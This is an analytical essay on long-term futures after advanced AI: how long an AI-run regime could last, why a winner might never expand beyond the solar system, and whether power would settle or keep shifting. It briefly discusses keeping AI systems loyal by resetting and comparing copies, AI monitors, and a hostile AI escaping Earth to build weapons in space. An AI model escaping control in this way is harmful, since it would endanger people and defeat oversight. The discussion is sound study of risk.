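Natural disasters alone could end the regime within a million years if it were as fragile as humanity is now. Ord estimates the risk that a natural disaster will permanently end civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year. At that rate, the regime would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years. An AI-run regime should do much better. The worst asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions threaten people mainly because dust blocks the sunlight that crops need, while machines could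 run on nuclear power.

Spreading out could make the regime either safer or more vulnerable. Suppose the ruler has *N* independent sites, and a failure at any one of them, such as a successful rebellion that spreads, would end its control everywhere. The chance of survival is then:

*P* = exp(−*NhT*)

If a regime has a thousand sites and the failure of any one would end it, each site needs a yearly failure rate below 7 in 10 billion for the regime to have at least an even chance of lasting a million years. If the sites are backups, the regime falls only when all of them fail together, so adding sites reduces the risk. A distant colony could be both a backup and a point of failure, because it would protect the regime's records from an asteroid but might also build an army and turn against the centre.

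Nobody knows what *h* would be, and averaging its possible values can be misleading. Suppose there is an even chance that a regime's design is sound, with a failure rate of one in a billion per year, and an even chance that it has a hidden flaw that raises the rate to one in 10,000. A sound regime would almost certainly last a million years, and a flawed one would almost certainly not, so the overall chance is about 50%. Averaging the two failure rates first would give almost no chance. We can therefore doubt that any particular regime would last and still take the possibility seriously.

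### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler could extend their control in stages, without a million-year plan from the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their power for only ten years, but use those years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40. If each period is long enough to prepare for a longer one, they have reached what he calls lock-in escape velocity.

The table shows the chance of staying in power under two made-up assumptions, because MacAskill doesn't say how risky each period would be. In one, the ruler has a 5% chance of losing power in every period. In the other, the risk starts at 5% and halves each period.

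| Periods completed | Total time | 5% risk in every period | Risk halves each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 310 years | 77% | 91% |
| 10 | About 10,000 years | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | About 10 million years | 36% | 90% |
| 27 | About 1.3 billion years | 25% | 90% |

Even the constant 5% risk per period assumes enormous progress. The yearly risk is about 0.5% in the first period but only about one in 100 million in the twentieth, which lasts more than five million years. If the risk stayed at 0.5% per year, the ruler would have only an even chance of lasting about 140 years.

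If the risk halves each time, just over half of the total risk comes in the first ten years. A ruler who started with a 20% risk would then have about a 65% chance of ruling indefinitely. Early mistakes would therefore matter far more than anything that went wrong a million years later.

Finnveden and colleagues give several reasons why a ruler might take this path. The ruler could spread the cost over time, use better technology as it became available, and wait to decide which values to make permanent. AI could also cause so much upheaval in a single human lifetime that leaders would need unusually stable institutions just to stay alive and in office. Once they had built those institutions, making them last longer might cost little.

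An open society might also have many chances to become a permanent regime. If the chance were 0.1% each year, the chance of it happening within 5,000 years would be 99%. The society could avoid this only by permanently making such a regime very unlikely, which would itself be a kind of lock-in.

### Would the goals stay the same?

Robin Hanson, the economist who led the work on "grabby" civilisations, argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that an agent could live forever and its values could still change. Cities, nations and firms can outlive their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but people keep altering it until it becomes unreliable. Hanson doubts that an AGI would keep its values in a separate part of its mind where learning could not affect them.

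Finnveden and colleagues share some of this doubt. Human values are mixed up with habits, intuitions and knowledge, and an AGI's might be too. A goal also depends on concepts that can stop fitting the world. Suppose a regime's purpose is to preserve democracy, and its citizens become able to make a million digital copies of themselves. The regime must decide whether each copy gets a vote. If it asks the original AI, that AI will first have to learn about digital people, and its answer may be one the founders never considered. It may be impossible to say whether that answer reflects value drift or a reasonable interpretation of the goal.

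Their main reply is that individual AIs could drift without the whole institution drifting, because the institution could keep resetting them and comparing them with fresh copies. This is persuasive for random changes. If each of a hundred copies has an independent 1% chance of changing its mind, a majority will almost never do so. But copies of one AI have the same weaknesses, so if a new argument would persuade one of them, adding more copies gives no protection. Fresh copies can object only if they recognise that something has gone wrong.

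The institution could still avoid the argument by refusing to investigate new ideas. Perfect stability is therefore more plausible for a ruler willing to stop thinking about difficult questions than for one that wants to keep learning. A ruler could also allow only a few kinds of change, for example by letting people vote on its goals while preventing coups. The institution might then last for millions of years while its policies changed.

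### Decay and failure to adapt

A regime might keep its goals and still become worse at pursuing them. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson points out that software and legal systems tend to become more complicated over time, as each change makes the next one harder. Programmers can simplify large software systems for a while, but they almost always replace them eventually. The Roman emperor Justinian had his empire's laws simplified, and Napoleon later adapted them, but a world government might have no successor to start over.

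Hanson's evidence on whether the risk of collapse rises with age is mixed. Older firms tend to grow more slowly, but their chance of dying doesn't seem to depend on their age, which is what the formula with a constant *h* assumes. But he also cites a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues that found premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged.

Even a slowly rising risk of failure would make a regime much less likely to last millions of years. A regime with a constant failure rate of one in 10 million per year would have a 90% chance of lasting a million years and a 74% chance of lasting three million. If the rate started at that level but rose steadily by another one in 10 million every 100,000 years, those chances would fall to 55% and less than 1%.

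Software deteriorates partly because its users want new features and the hardware around it changes. A ruler that prevented such changes would remove much of the cause of this deterioration. It could also restart a well-tested version of its government, which no empire could do. But an old version might be unable to run a world that had changed since its creation. A ruler that halted technology too early might also be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

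Competition normally exposes bad policies, because badly run countries and companies fall behind. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson argues that stronger governments could let societies function with less competition, which would allow their cultures to drift further into dysfunction. A world ruler might survive such dysfunction for a very long time because nobody could replace it. Its mistakes would end its rule only if they damaged something it needed, such as its power supply or its checks on its own AI systems.

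MacAskill does not recommend making today's values permanent, and he warned in a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin that trying to do so could lock in errors before anyone noticed them. This is a moral objection to lock-in, and it gives little reason to think that lock-in would fail, because a mistaken belief about what makes life good could last as long as a correct one.

### Rivals inside and outside

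Officials who all had the same mind could still fight for power. MacAskill imagines Stalin making copies of himself to fill the Politburo, the police and the army. But *AGI and Lock-in* points out that copies of a human brain could come into conflict because each would seek its own happiness. A government of Stalins might therefore be especially prone to plots, since each would want to be in charge. AI systems that all wanted the same outcome, whoever achieved it, would have less reason to fight.

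Distance makes control harder to keep. Copies a thousand light years apart would need two thousand years to exchange a question and an answer. Finnveden and colleagues think distant colonies could stay true to the same goals if each kept a perfect record of them, along with fixed rules for settling disagreements. That would not help if a colony began to ignore the rules. A ruler that stayed within a few neighbouring solar systems could check on its officials much more often.

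In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), Holden Karnofsky lists competition between societies as the source of change that technology seems least likely to remove. A government with complete control of its own people might still face attack from outside. He thinks this danger could disappear if the first country to develop advanced AI gained an overwhelming lead, if the main powers divided up the galaxy, or if settlements in space were much easier to defend than to attack. Only the first would produce a single winner.

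Hanson doubts that any one power would suddenly gain such a lead. Even if one did, he expects it to meet aliens in roughly a billion years, so its rule would not last forever. That would still leave time for it to rule for millions of years. Finnveden and colleagues also regard aliens as the most likely threat to an otherwise stable regime. Hanson does warn that global powers strong enough to limit competition, even for good reasons, could themselves lock in the world's values.

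### An untested idea

Karnofsky calls his earlier discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says he is far from confident about it. *AGI and Lock-in* has since made a much more detailed case, but no one has tested an institution run by AGI. History offers little support either, because no government has lasted even 10,000 years.

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* compares society to molten glass that may soon cool and set. The blog post *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls the book's claim that history moves from early flexibility to later rigidity contentious. In his later essay, MacAskill answers a similar doubt by arguing that constant change in the past doesn't guarantee constant change in the future, since a roulette ball moves unpredictably before it settles. The comparison shows that a period of change can end, but the case that human history will settle depends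 on whether AI can remove the causes of change.

A ruler relying on observation alone would need about 4.3 million years without a failure to be 95% confident that a regime was stable enough, meaning that its yearly failure rate was below 7 in 10 million. The ruler might reach the same confidence sooner by running 43,000 independent simulated institutions for a century each. But the simulations would include only the dangers their designers had thought of, and would probably run on AI systems with the same blind spots as the real regime.

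## Why might a winner leave the galaxy unused?

A winner that lasted a million years would have time to cross the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light, and the launches would use a tiny share of the Sun's energy. It would therefore need a reason to stay home. It might already have everything it wants in the solar system, fear what its colonies would become, think expansion is wrong, or be in no hurry. Most of these are stronger reasons against settling the whole galaxy than against sending machines to a few nearby stars.

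### Goals that need few resources

A superintelligence could have almost any goal. It might value untouched nature, dislike waste, or care only about what happens near the Sun. If it wanted only to govern one planet well, it might have no use for other stars. Its developers might choose such goals because an AI that kept to local tasks would seem safer.

Yudkowsky and Soares think such contentment is unlikely. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their book, they point out that a diver with enough air stops wanting more air, but a diver who also wants to improve the world is never fully satisfied, because there is always more to do. Likewise, an AI with many complicated goals would never be fully satisfied if extra resources could always serve even one of them.

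A modest goal could lead to expansion in two other ways. An AI might never be quite certain that it had succeeded, and might use a galaxy's resources to become slightly more confident. Or it might want to protect something forever, and so build defences against aliens who could arrive millions of years later. Even an AI that wanted only to paint one car red could use more energy to check the colour and stop anyone from repainting it.

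Impatience would rarely stop such an AI from expanding. Suppose it sends a 500-tonne factory to a star four light years away. The trip takes 40 years at a tenth of light speed, and the factory needs another 30 years to build a swarm of collectors. If the star is as bright as the Sun, one year of its output returns more than 500 billion times the energy used for the launch. Launching would be a loss only if the AI valued resources about a third less for each year it had to wait for them.

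But one unlimited goal is not always enough to make an AI expand, because expansion could threaten goals it has already met. Suppose an AI can get 99% of what it wants inside the solar system and the last 1% from the rest of the universe. If it thinks expansion carries more than a 1% chance of losing everything, it should stay in the solar system. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to study agents whose desires are picked at random. He finds that they lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving the desires they have. Such an agent might expand to remove outside threats, or it might refuse to expand because colonies are unpredictable.

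### Colonies that stop obeying

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Robin Hanson predicts that a strong world government would see independent colonies as a threat to its achievements. He suggests that within a few centuries such a government might be limiting economic competition, population growth and changes in values. A colony that set its own rules could let its population grow rapidly, adopt new values and build industries that outcompete those at home. It would also lower the status of central officials.

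Distance makes close supervision impossible. Even a colony 25 light years away would wait 50 years for an answer, and if the colonists had an equal say in government, decisions at home would take that long too. One of Hanson's readers doubted that sending a governor and a garrison would help, since they would wait generations for supplies or replacements and have little reason to obey.

A ruler could try to settle these matters before launch by giving each colony the same AI and a perfect record of the ruler's goals, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) also think that decisions made before launch could last after contact ends, especially if they are self-enforcing. A ruler would therefore most fear losing control if it kept its AI systems loyal by inspecting and resetting them, which it could do at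 home but not at another star.

A ruler might use distant stars without settling them. *Governments Might Prefer Bringing Resources Back to the Solar System*, an essay written for the research group Arb, suggests sending machines to mine other star systems and ship the proceeds home. The ruler would keep direct control of everything the machines collected, and no independent societies would arise that could fight one another. This would suit a ruler that wanted power for itself, since it would gain nothing from a colony it could not govern. A ruler that wanted as many happy lives as possible could benefit even from a colony it did not govern, if the colony shared its values.

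Shipping hydrogen fuel from other stars would either use most of its fusion energy or take a very long time. Hydrogen turns about 0.7% of its mass into energy when it fuses into helium, and accelerating it to a tenth of light speed takes energy equal to about 0.5% of its mass. At a hundredth of light speed, the launch would use less than 1% of the fuel's fusion energy, but a cargo from a star 1,000 light years away would take 100,000 years to arrive.

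The plan also needs machines that can mine a star system, copy themselves and guard their cargo, yet never become independent. Machines that capable would be hard to distinguish from a colony. If the ruler could trust them for a million years, it could probably trust settlers made the same way. If the plan worked, the galaxy would be in use even though everyone lived around the Sun.

### Dangers that grow with the number of settlements

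Distant settlements can help a civilisation survive local disasters such as asteroid impacts, but Jordan Stone (2025) argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that they make other dangers worse. Stone lists ten dangers that might destroy a civilisation of any size, wherever in it they began.

One possibility is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, and a high enough concentration of energy might create a bubble of a more stable state. The bubble would grow at the speed of light and tear apart all the matter it reached. Another possibility is strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more strange matter on contact. The first two columns of figures below are Stone's best guesses, and the last is their product.

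| Danger | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Changes to fundamental physics | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Interactions with other universes | 10% | 100% | 10% |
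| Societal collapse or loss of value | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% | 68% |

If the ten dangers were independent, the chance that at least one was both possible and deadly would be over 99%. Stone suspects that the list contains fewer than half of the dangers that exist. Even a tiny risk per settlement would add up. A civilisation that settled 100 billion star systems would have an even chance of lasting a billion years only if each system had less than a 7 in 10¹⁹ chance per century of starting a disaster that ended it.

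There are good replies to several items on the list:

- **Self-replicating machines.** A swarm with lasers might kill young civilisations, but an advanced one could watch for such machines and destroy their weapons early.
- **Vacuum decay.** The 50% figure draws on a survey about whether decay is possible in principle, and the survey gave a much lower chance that anyone could trigger it.
- **Societal collapse.** This category is very broad, and a collapse in one star system would not automatically spread to the others.
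- **Superintelligence and aliens.** Both entries assume that attackers beat defenders once technology is advanced enough. A distant attacker has to concentrate its energy on a small target, and the defender can keep moving the target unpredictably.

Stone assumes that advanced technology could bring about almost any event that physics allows, which is doubtful. Physicists can calculate how a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms would behave, but nobody could make one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms of matter.

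Suppose the replies ruled out four of the dangers (self-replicating machines, societal collapse, superintelligence and aliens) and cut the chance for vacuum decay to 10%. The chance that at least one of the remaining six was real would still be about 48%. These numbers are guesses about very speculative physics, but they show that Stone's argument doesn't depend on the dangers with the clearest replies, since it requires only one danger that someone could trigger and no one could stop.

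The argument depends on settlements acting independently. If the same well-tested AI ran all of them and would never attempt a dangerous experiment, a new settlement would add very little risk. AI monitors could also travel with the settlers to prevent such experiments. Interstellar travel is slow and difficult, so highly capable AI would probably have a long time to study the dangers before many people left.

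Even if Stone is right about the dangers, staying in one place may not be the safest choice. Let *q* be the chance that a local disaster destroys any one settlement over some long period, *r* the chance that any one settlement starts a galaxy-wide disaster, and *n* the number of settlements. The chance of losing everything is roughly:

*q*ⁿ + [1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ]

The table uses made-up values of 10% for *q* and one in a million for *r*.

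| Settlements | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 6 | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% |

With these values, six is the safest number of settlements. A cautious ruler might therefore settle a few nearby stars and leave the other hundreds of billions alone.

Stone wants a ban on interstellar travel only until someone designs a government that could prevent such disasters everywhere. That government would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers and be impossible to overthrow or avoid. It would have to know every route to disaster, notice anyone who took one and be able to stop them. It would also have to deal with any aliens it met. Stone says parts of this specification basically describe God. Alternatively, people could expand only into digital worlds and use the physical universe as a source of materials.

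### Expansion as a moral mistake

A ruler might also refuse to expand for fear of starting a catastrophic war. The philosopher Phil Torres argues that settling space could lead to one, and the blog post *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) sets out the argument. Hobbes thought that people with no common government would fight over scarce resources, for their own safety, and for a reputation that deterred attackers. Torres argues that space colonies could never have a common government, because they would be too far apart and would evolve into different species that did not understand one another. Their weapons might also be too powerful for deterrence to work, and they might lack the trade and democracy that help to keep the peace between countries.

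The post replies that isolation should make war less likely. Colonies 200 light years apart would not compete for the same resources and would have little reason to care what the others did. Staying on one crowded planet might be riskier.

Ćirković (2018) adds in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that invaders would arrive after a long journey without a supply line, and the defenders could destroy whatever they had come to take. Billions of undefended stars would be easier targets. He also doubts that anyone could build the galaxy-destroying weapons that Torres fears. Scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns. This is a strong argument against the possibility of one enormous weapon, but self-copying weapons could kill everyone without scattering the stars.

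Ćirković also argues that minds able to redesign themselves would become just as diverse on Earth, where their enemies would be much closer. A ruler that banned colonies to prevent diversity would therefore have to suppress it at home too, which Ćirković finds repugnant. This objection may persuade a free society, but a dictator who already controls what everyone thinks would readily accept suppressing diversity at home.

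The political scientist Daniel Deudney wants to limit space activity to work that protects Earth. According to Roy (2020), a critical review of Deudney's book *Dark Skies*, one reason is that anyone who can steer an asteroid away from Earth can also steer one towards it. Deudney also expects that settlements with fragile life support would have to control their inhabitants very tightly. Roy replies that colonies might be the only outside check on a tyrannical world government. That would give such a government another reason to ban them.

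A ruler who cared mainly about suffering might leave the galaxy unused because expansion could cause more of it. Tomasik (2011) writes in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* that colonising space would probably increase total suffering even if human values guided it. But the ruler would also have to consider Ćirković's point that aliens might take the galaxy's resources instead and cause more suffering than humans would.

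### Institutions with no reason to go

A winner might stay on Earth because nobody has told its AI to leave. The AI might faithfully obey an army, a police force or a government whose leaders don't care about space or have no legal authority to colonise it.

*Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* warns that leaving space unused could be fatal if a hostile AI escaped from Earth. The AI could use resources in space to build a laser with a beam wider than the planet, or to steer a large meteorite towards Earth. The essay concludes that a defender must take at least enough resources to beat any weapon someone could build from the rest. A reader replied that large, thin structures in space are easy to break, so an AI on Earth could destroy the laser with few resources. The author largely agreed, but thought the escaped AI could avoid this by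 building farther away.

The lack of a mandate to expand into space is a poor explanation for a galaxy that stays empty for millions of years. The winning institution could give itself a mandate by passing a single law, and the threat of a hostile AI would give it a reason to do so. The lack of a mandate might last if the institution had made its constitution impossible to amend before anyone thought about space. Even if it expanded to defend itself, it might stop at the outer solar system if that gave it enough resources to beat any fugitive.

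### A winner that waits

Some winners might intend to expand later. Stone recommends a long period of reflection before the first interstellar mission, because a self-spreading civilisation that turned out to have bad values or weak safeguards would be hard to call back. Even a million years of reflection would put very little of the reachable universe out of range.

A much longer wait might appeal to an AI that wanted to do as much computing as possible. Erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

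*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings. The coldest surroundings widely available will eventually be the radiation left over from the Big Bang, which is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero and cools as space expands. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković calculate that its temperature will fall to a hundred-millionth of a degree in about 270 billion years and reach its minimum in about 1.4 trillion. A given amount of energy would then allow about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it does today. Sandberg and his colleagues suggest that advanced civilisations might sleep until then, which they call aestivation, the summer equivalent of hibernation.

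Such a civilisation would normally expand before it went dormant, to collect matter while other galaxies were still within reach. If the 10³⁰ figure is right, waiting with only the Sun's matter would still let it do far more computing than using all 2 × 10²¹ reachable stars immediately. But it could do even more by collecting the stars and then waiting, so the benefit of computing in a colder universe is no reason to leave them unused.

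The benefit of waiting may also be much smaller than 10³⁰, because the calculation assumes that a computer has to release its waste heat into the background radiation. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković note that a computer could erase information by using up an ordered store of atomic spins instead of energy, although making such a store would usually take work. Much of the matter in today's universe is far from maximum disorder. If a civilisation could use that matter to absorb the disorder its computers produce, it might not need to wait for the universe to cool.

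### Could a ban hold?

The galaxy stays unused only as long as the winner's reason for staying home holds. Hanson warns that if even one group escapes a ban on expansion and keeps expanding, it can undo all the ban's earlier successes. One of his readers pointed out that people still escape from North Korea despite its extreme restrictions on leaving.

Every launch would have to start from the same solar system, which would give the ruler a great advantage. Light takes only about four hours to travel from the Sun to Neptune, so guards within the system could coordinate far better than governors at different stars. The ruler would not need to control distant colonies if the guards could prevent anyone from founding one.

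Whether anyone could launch a probe without the ruler's guards noticing depends partly on how small a self-copying probe can be. Launching a 500-tonne factory at a tenth of light speed, along with the rocket it needs to stop, would take more energy than humanity now uses in four years, and guards could hardly miss that. Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator would need a probe of only about 360 grams, and a large power station could supply the launch energy in two days. A ruler planning for a million years could not assume that nobody would ever build such a replicator.

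Fugitives who travelled slowly would need even less energy, but the ruler might catch them. A ship travelling at 1% of light speed would take 1,000 years to reach a star ten light years away. A pursuer at 10% of light speed could leave almost 900 years later and still arrive first. Stone similarly suggests that later missions could overtake the first settlers and invite them to join a common government. But the ruler would have to know where the fugitives were going, and trust the pursuers to come home or destroy themselves afterwards.

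Local control could therefore be enough for a long time, particularly if self-copying probes have to be large. A ruler could make control easier by letting people live in virtual worlds with no access to machines outside. The machines that maintained those worlds could still escape, and so could the guards. The ruler or its successors might also lift the ban on expansion. If the chance of an escape or a reversal were 1 in 10,000 per year, the ban would have a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting 100,000.

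A ban on expansion is also harder to enforce after a violation than most laws. A government can arrest a thief or retake a rebellious province, but it may never catch every descendant of a probe that has copied itself at several stars. Whoever escaped would then fill the galaxy and spread their values through it, even if the original ruler remained secure at home.

### Does the silent sky show that winners stay at home?

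The sky would look as empty as it does if most alien winners stayed at home or if there were none, but the first explanation requires civilisations to behave much more alike. Suppose a thousand older civilisations lived close enough for us to notice if they expanded, and each had only a 1% chance of doing so. The chance that all of them stayed at home would be about 0.004%.

The empty sky is still some evidence that winners stay at home, but its strength depends on how common civilisations are. Suppose that, before looking at the sky, someone gives a 10% chance that practically all winners stay at home and, independently, a 50% chance that there are a thousand older civilisations nearby rather than none. An empty sky almost rules out a thousand neighbours with even a small tendency to expand, so it raises the chance that winners stay at home from 10% to about 18%. If the chance of a thousand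 neighbours had been only 10%, it would rise to just 11%. Since we have good reasons to think civilisations may be very rare, the empty sky is only weak evidence about what winners do.

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković accept that some civilisations might wait for a colder universe without expanding first, but say this would not explain why we see no sign of aliens, because it would leave the stars free for anyone else who wanted them. Hanson speculates that some UFOs might belong to aliens who have banned expansion and have come here to stop humans from breaking the ban. Such aliens would already have left home, at least to keep watch.

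### How much would be lost?

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many lives could be supported by the 10¹³ stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. If computers powered by each star performed 10⁴² operations a second, and a human mind needed 10¹⁷, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ people at once. Delaying their use by a century would therefore forgo about 10³⁸ lives of a hundred years each. Even with only ten billion biological humans around each star, every second of delay would forgo more than ten trillion lives.

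If value grows in proportion to resources, a winner that used only the Sun would give up almost all the possible value. If value grows more slowly, the winner would give up less. The table compares a full Dyson swarm around the Sun with use of every reachable star.

| How value depends on resources | Share of value lost by never leaving |
|---|---|
| It grows in proportion | All but about 1 part in 2 × 10²¹ |
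| Each tenfold increase beyond Earth's sunlight adds the same amount | About 70% |
| It stops growing once the Sun is in full use | None |

Someone might also hold a mixed view, in which some goods level off and others do not. If a tenth of the value of full expansion came from goods that grow in proportion to resources, staying at home would lose at least that tenth. Bostrom similarly argues that even if the value of diversity grew more slowly as a population got larger, the loss would still be huge as long as some other important good kept growing with the population.

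The number of people matters less on some moral views than on others. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb, 2023) compares three. On the total view, the value of a future is the sum of everyone's well-being, so trillions of extra happy people make it far better. On the average view, well-being per person is what counts. On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and a person who never exists has missed nothing.

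Gottlieb argues that even on the average view, the long-run future matters enormously, because future people would greatly outnumber everyone alive now. This is a strong reason to avoid extinction but a weaker one to leave the solar system, because a civilisation that stayed at home could also last billions of years and have a vast population. Expansion would raise the average only if the people it added were better off than those at home.

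On the strict person-affecting view, the loss from not expanding depends on how much present people could have gained. If the winner shared the Sun's output equally among eight billion people, each would have more than 2,000 times the energy that all of humanity uses now. Bostrom observes that Bill Gates doesn't seem much happier than many people with far less money, which suggests that energy beyond this might add little to their happiness. But he also thinks advanced technology could find new uses for resources, such as much greater mental powers and lives lasting billions of years. People who could use resources this way might lose a great deal by staying in the solar system.

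How bad it would be for the winner not to expand also depends on who the winner is. If it were a cruel AI, people elsewhere would be fortunate that it never left. Aliens might also use the stars the winner ignored, so the resources would not necessarily be wasted.

Delaying expansion usually loses far less than never expanding. *Astronomical waste*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that writers often use Bostrom's phrase for the loss from never expanding, although he coined it for the loss from delay. Bostrom calculates that reducing the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years and 1% of a billion years is 10 million.

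A long pause for reflection can also end with the winner never expanding. Suppose expansion has a 50% chance of going well if it starts now, and 10,000 years of reflection would raise that chance to 70%. By Ord's figures, the pause would put only about 0.0002% of the reachable volume out of range. But suppose each century also brings a 0.1% chance that the winner permanently gives up on expansion. After 10,000 years, there is a 90% chance that it is still willing to expand, so the overall chance of a good expansion is about 63%, which is better than starting now. If it waits 100,000 years and learns nothing more, the overall chance falls to about 26%, which is worse than starting now.

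## If nobody wins, does power settle or keep shifting?

If no actor gets far enough ahead to rule the others, they could settle into a division where each keeps its share, or power could keep shifting. The outcome depends mainly on how hard it is to take territory by force and whether rivals can make promises that hold. Defence looks strong between galaxies but much weaker within one solar system, so a lasting division would probably first have to survive a dangerous period while the rivals still share the solar system.

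### How to tell them apart

One test is whether an old list of owners stays accurate. If power has settled, a list made in the year 10,000 would still be roughly right a million years later, except where owners had agreed to sell or give something away. If power keeps shifting, wars, collapses and new alliances would soon make the list useless.

Fighting is a poor guide to whether power has settled. Two powers could bombard each other for a million years without either gaining a star, and power could pass peacefully from one bloc to another as the first went bankrupt.

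Power can also shift without changing the map of territory. If the values of the AI systems running a galaxy slowly changed, its borders would stay the same, but it would be run according to different values.

### Three ways to escape competition

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls the future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land. This supported larger populations, which usually won fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming.

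An evolutionary future doesn't have to involve flux, since competition could force everyone into the same way of life and leave the same owners in place. But the conditions that might end competition are also the main ones that might stop power from shifting. Assadi identifies three: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, and a strong advantage for defence. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, then:

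P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

This is a minimum because a world government could exist and still allow competition to continue. Assadi gives no figures. If each of the three probabilities were 50%, the minimum would be 12.5%. For the minimum to fall below 1% with three equal probabilities, someone would have to be about 78% confident at every step that the condition would be met. These figures assume that humanity neither dies out nor loses control to AI first.

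The weak point is the assumption that competition always determines the outcome when nothing stops it. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. Assadi thinks this makes them less competitive, yet they have not collapsed. He replies that the freedom to make such choices may be temporary, because technology now changes too fast for any set of institutions to drive out the others, and most people live far above subsistence. If invention and growth ended, competition would have much longer to eliminate less competitive institutions.

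**World government.** Human societies have grown from bands to cities to empires, but no state has ever ruled the whole world. Countries could hand over power voluntarily, though today's global bodies can't use force against members that defy them. The International Atomic Energy Agency mostly offers help with nuclear energy and withholds it from states that seek weapons. One country might become powerful enough to conquer the rest, but wealth alone may not be enough. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, yet its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence. A world government would also have to last. One that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only about a thousandth of the time Earth may remain habitable.

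Groups can sometimes coordinate without a ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered fishing spots, drew lots for them, and moved along one spot each day. They policed the scheme themselves.

Great powers find this harder, partly because they hide information from one another. The United States can't easily prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without revealing how an enemy could prevent the retaliation. Assadi suggests that new cryptographic methods might let states prove such facts without revealing anything else.

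Wealth might also make war less tempting. Suppose a ruler holds half the galaxy and could fight a war with a 60% chance of ending up with 99% of it and a 40% chance of ending up with 1%. A ruler who valued every star equally would gain on average by fighting, but one who valued each doubling of their territory equally would not, because winning would add about one doubling and losing would undo more than five. Most people are closer to the second ruler, but an AI might value every star equally.

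If defence became strong enough, each group could ignore its competitors without losing its territory. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because, for a long time, farmers had no ships that could reach them. Assadi isn't sure that the most advanced technology will favour defence. Even if it does, people might have to consume less now to secure a place in the distant future, and they may be unwilling to.

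### War between galaxies

Defence dominance means that, with the technology available, holding territory requires far fewer resources than capturing it. In a 2026 video for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin presents an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that defence would be dominant in a war between galaxies. Millidge imagines two civilisations that have each invented everything useful and control all the energy of their own galaxy. They are 2.5 million light years apart, the distance from the Milky Way to Andromeda, and are bound by the known laws of physics.

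The fastest weapon is a laser. Wiblin says an attacker who combined the lasers around a huge number of stars could deliver about 10³⁵ watts to a planet-sized target. Blowing Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so the beam could do it in roughly a thousandth of a second (Wiblin says a few microseconds, which doesn't match his own figures). The target would get no warning, since the first light to arrive would be the beam itself.

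Aiming the beam is difficult because the attacker sees the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit over those five million years, but a habitat with an engine can change course. Ignoring gravity, a habitat that changed its speed by one metre per second could end up anywhere within about 160 billion kilometres of where the attacker expected it. A beam wide enough to cover that whole area would still be about 900 times as strong as sunlight on Earth, so this change would not quite save the habitat. If the habitat changed its speed by 100 metres per second, the beam would have to cover an area 10,000 times larger and would be less than a tenth as strong as sunlight on Earth.

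Wiblin therefore recommends that a cautious civilisation remove the hydrogen from its stars and live in billions of moving habitats, which could use the hydrogen as fusion fuel.

An attacker could hit moving habitats with projectiles travelling at close to the speed of light. They need no explosives, because the collision alone would destroy almost anything, and they can steer towards a target as they approach. But they travel slower than light, so the defender might see the launch before they arrive. For a distance of *L* light years and a speed *v*:

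warning in years = *L* × (*c*/*v* − 1)

A projectile from Andromeda would give about 280,000 years of warning at 90% of the speed of light, and about 25,000 years at 99%. An attacker might hide the launch, but a defender who noticed the projectile only after it entered the Milky Way could still have decades or centuries to respond.

The defender only has to make the projectile miss, not destroy it. A laser can push the projectile sideways by burning off part of its surface, and can blind its sensors so that it can't correct its course. Since space is almost empty, a projectile that misses its target will probably hit nothing else.

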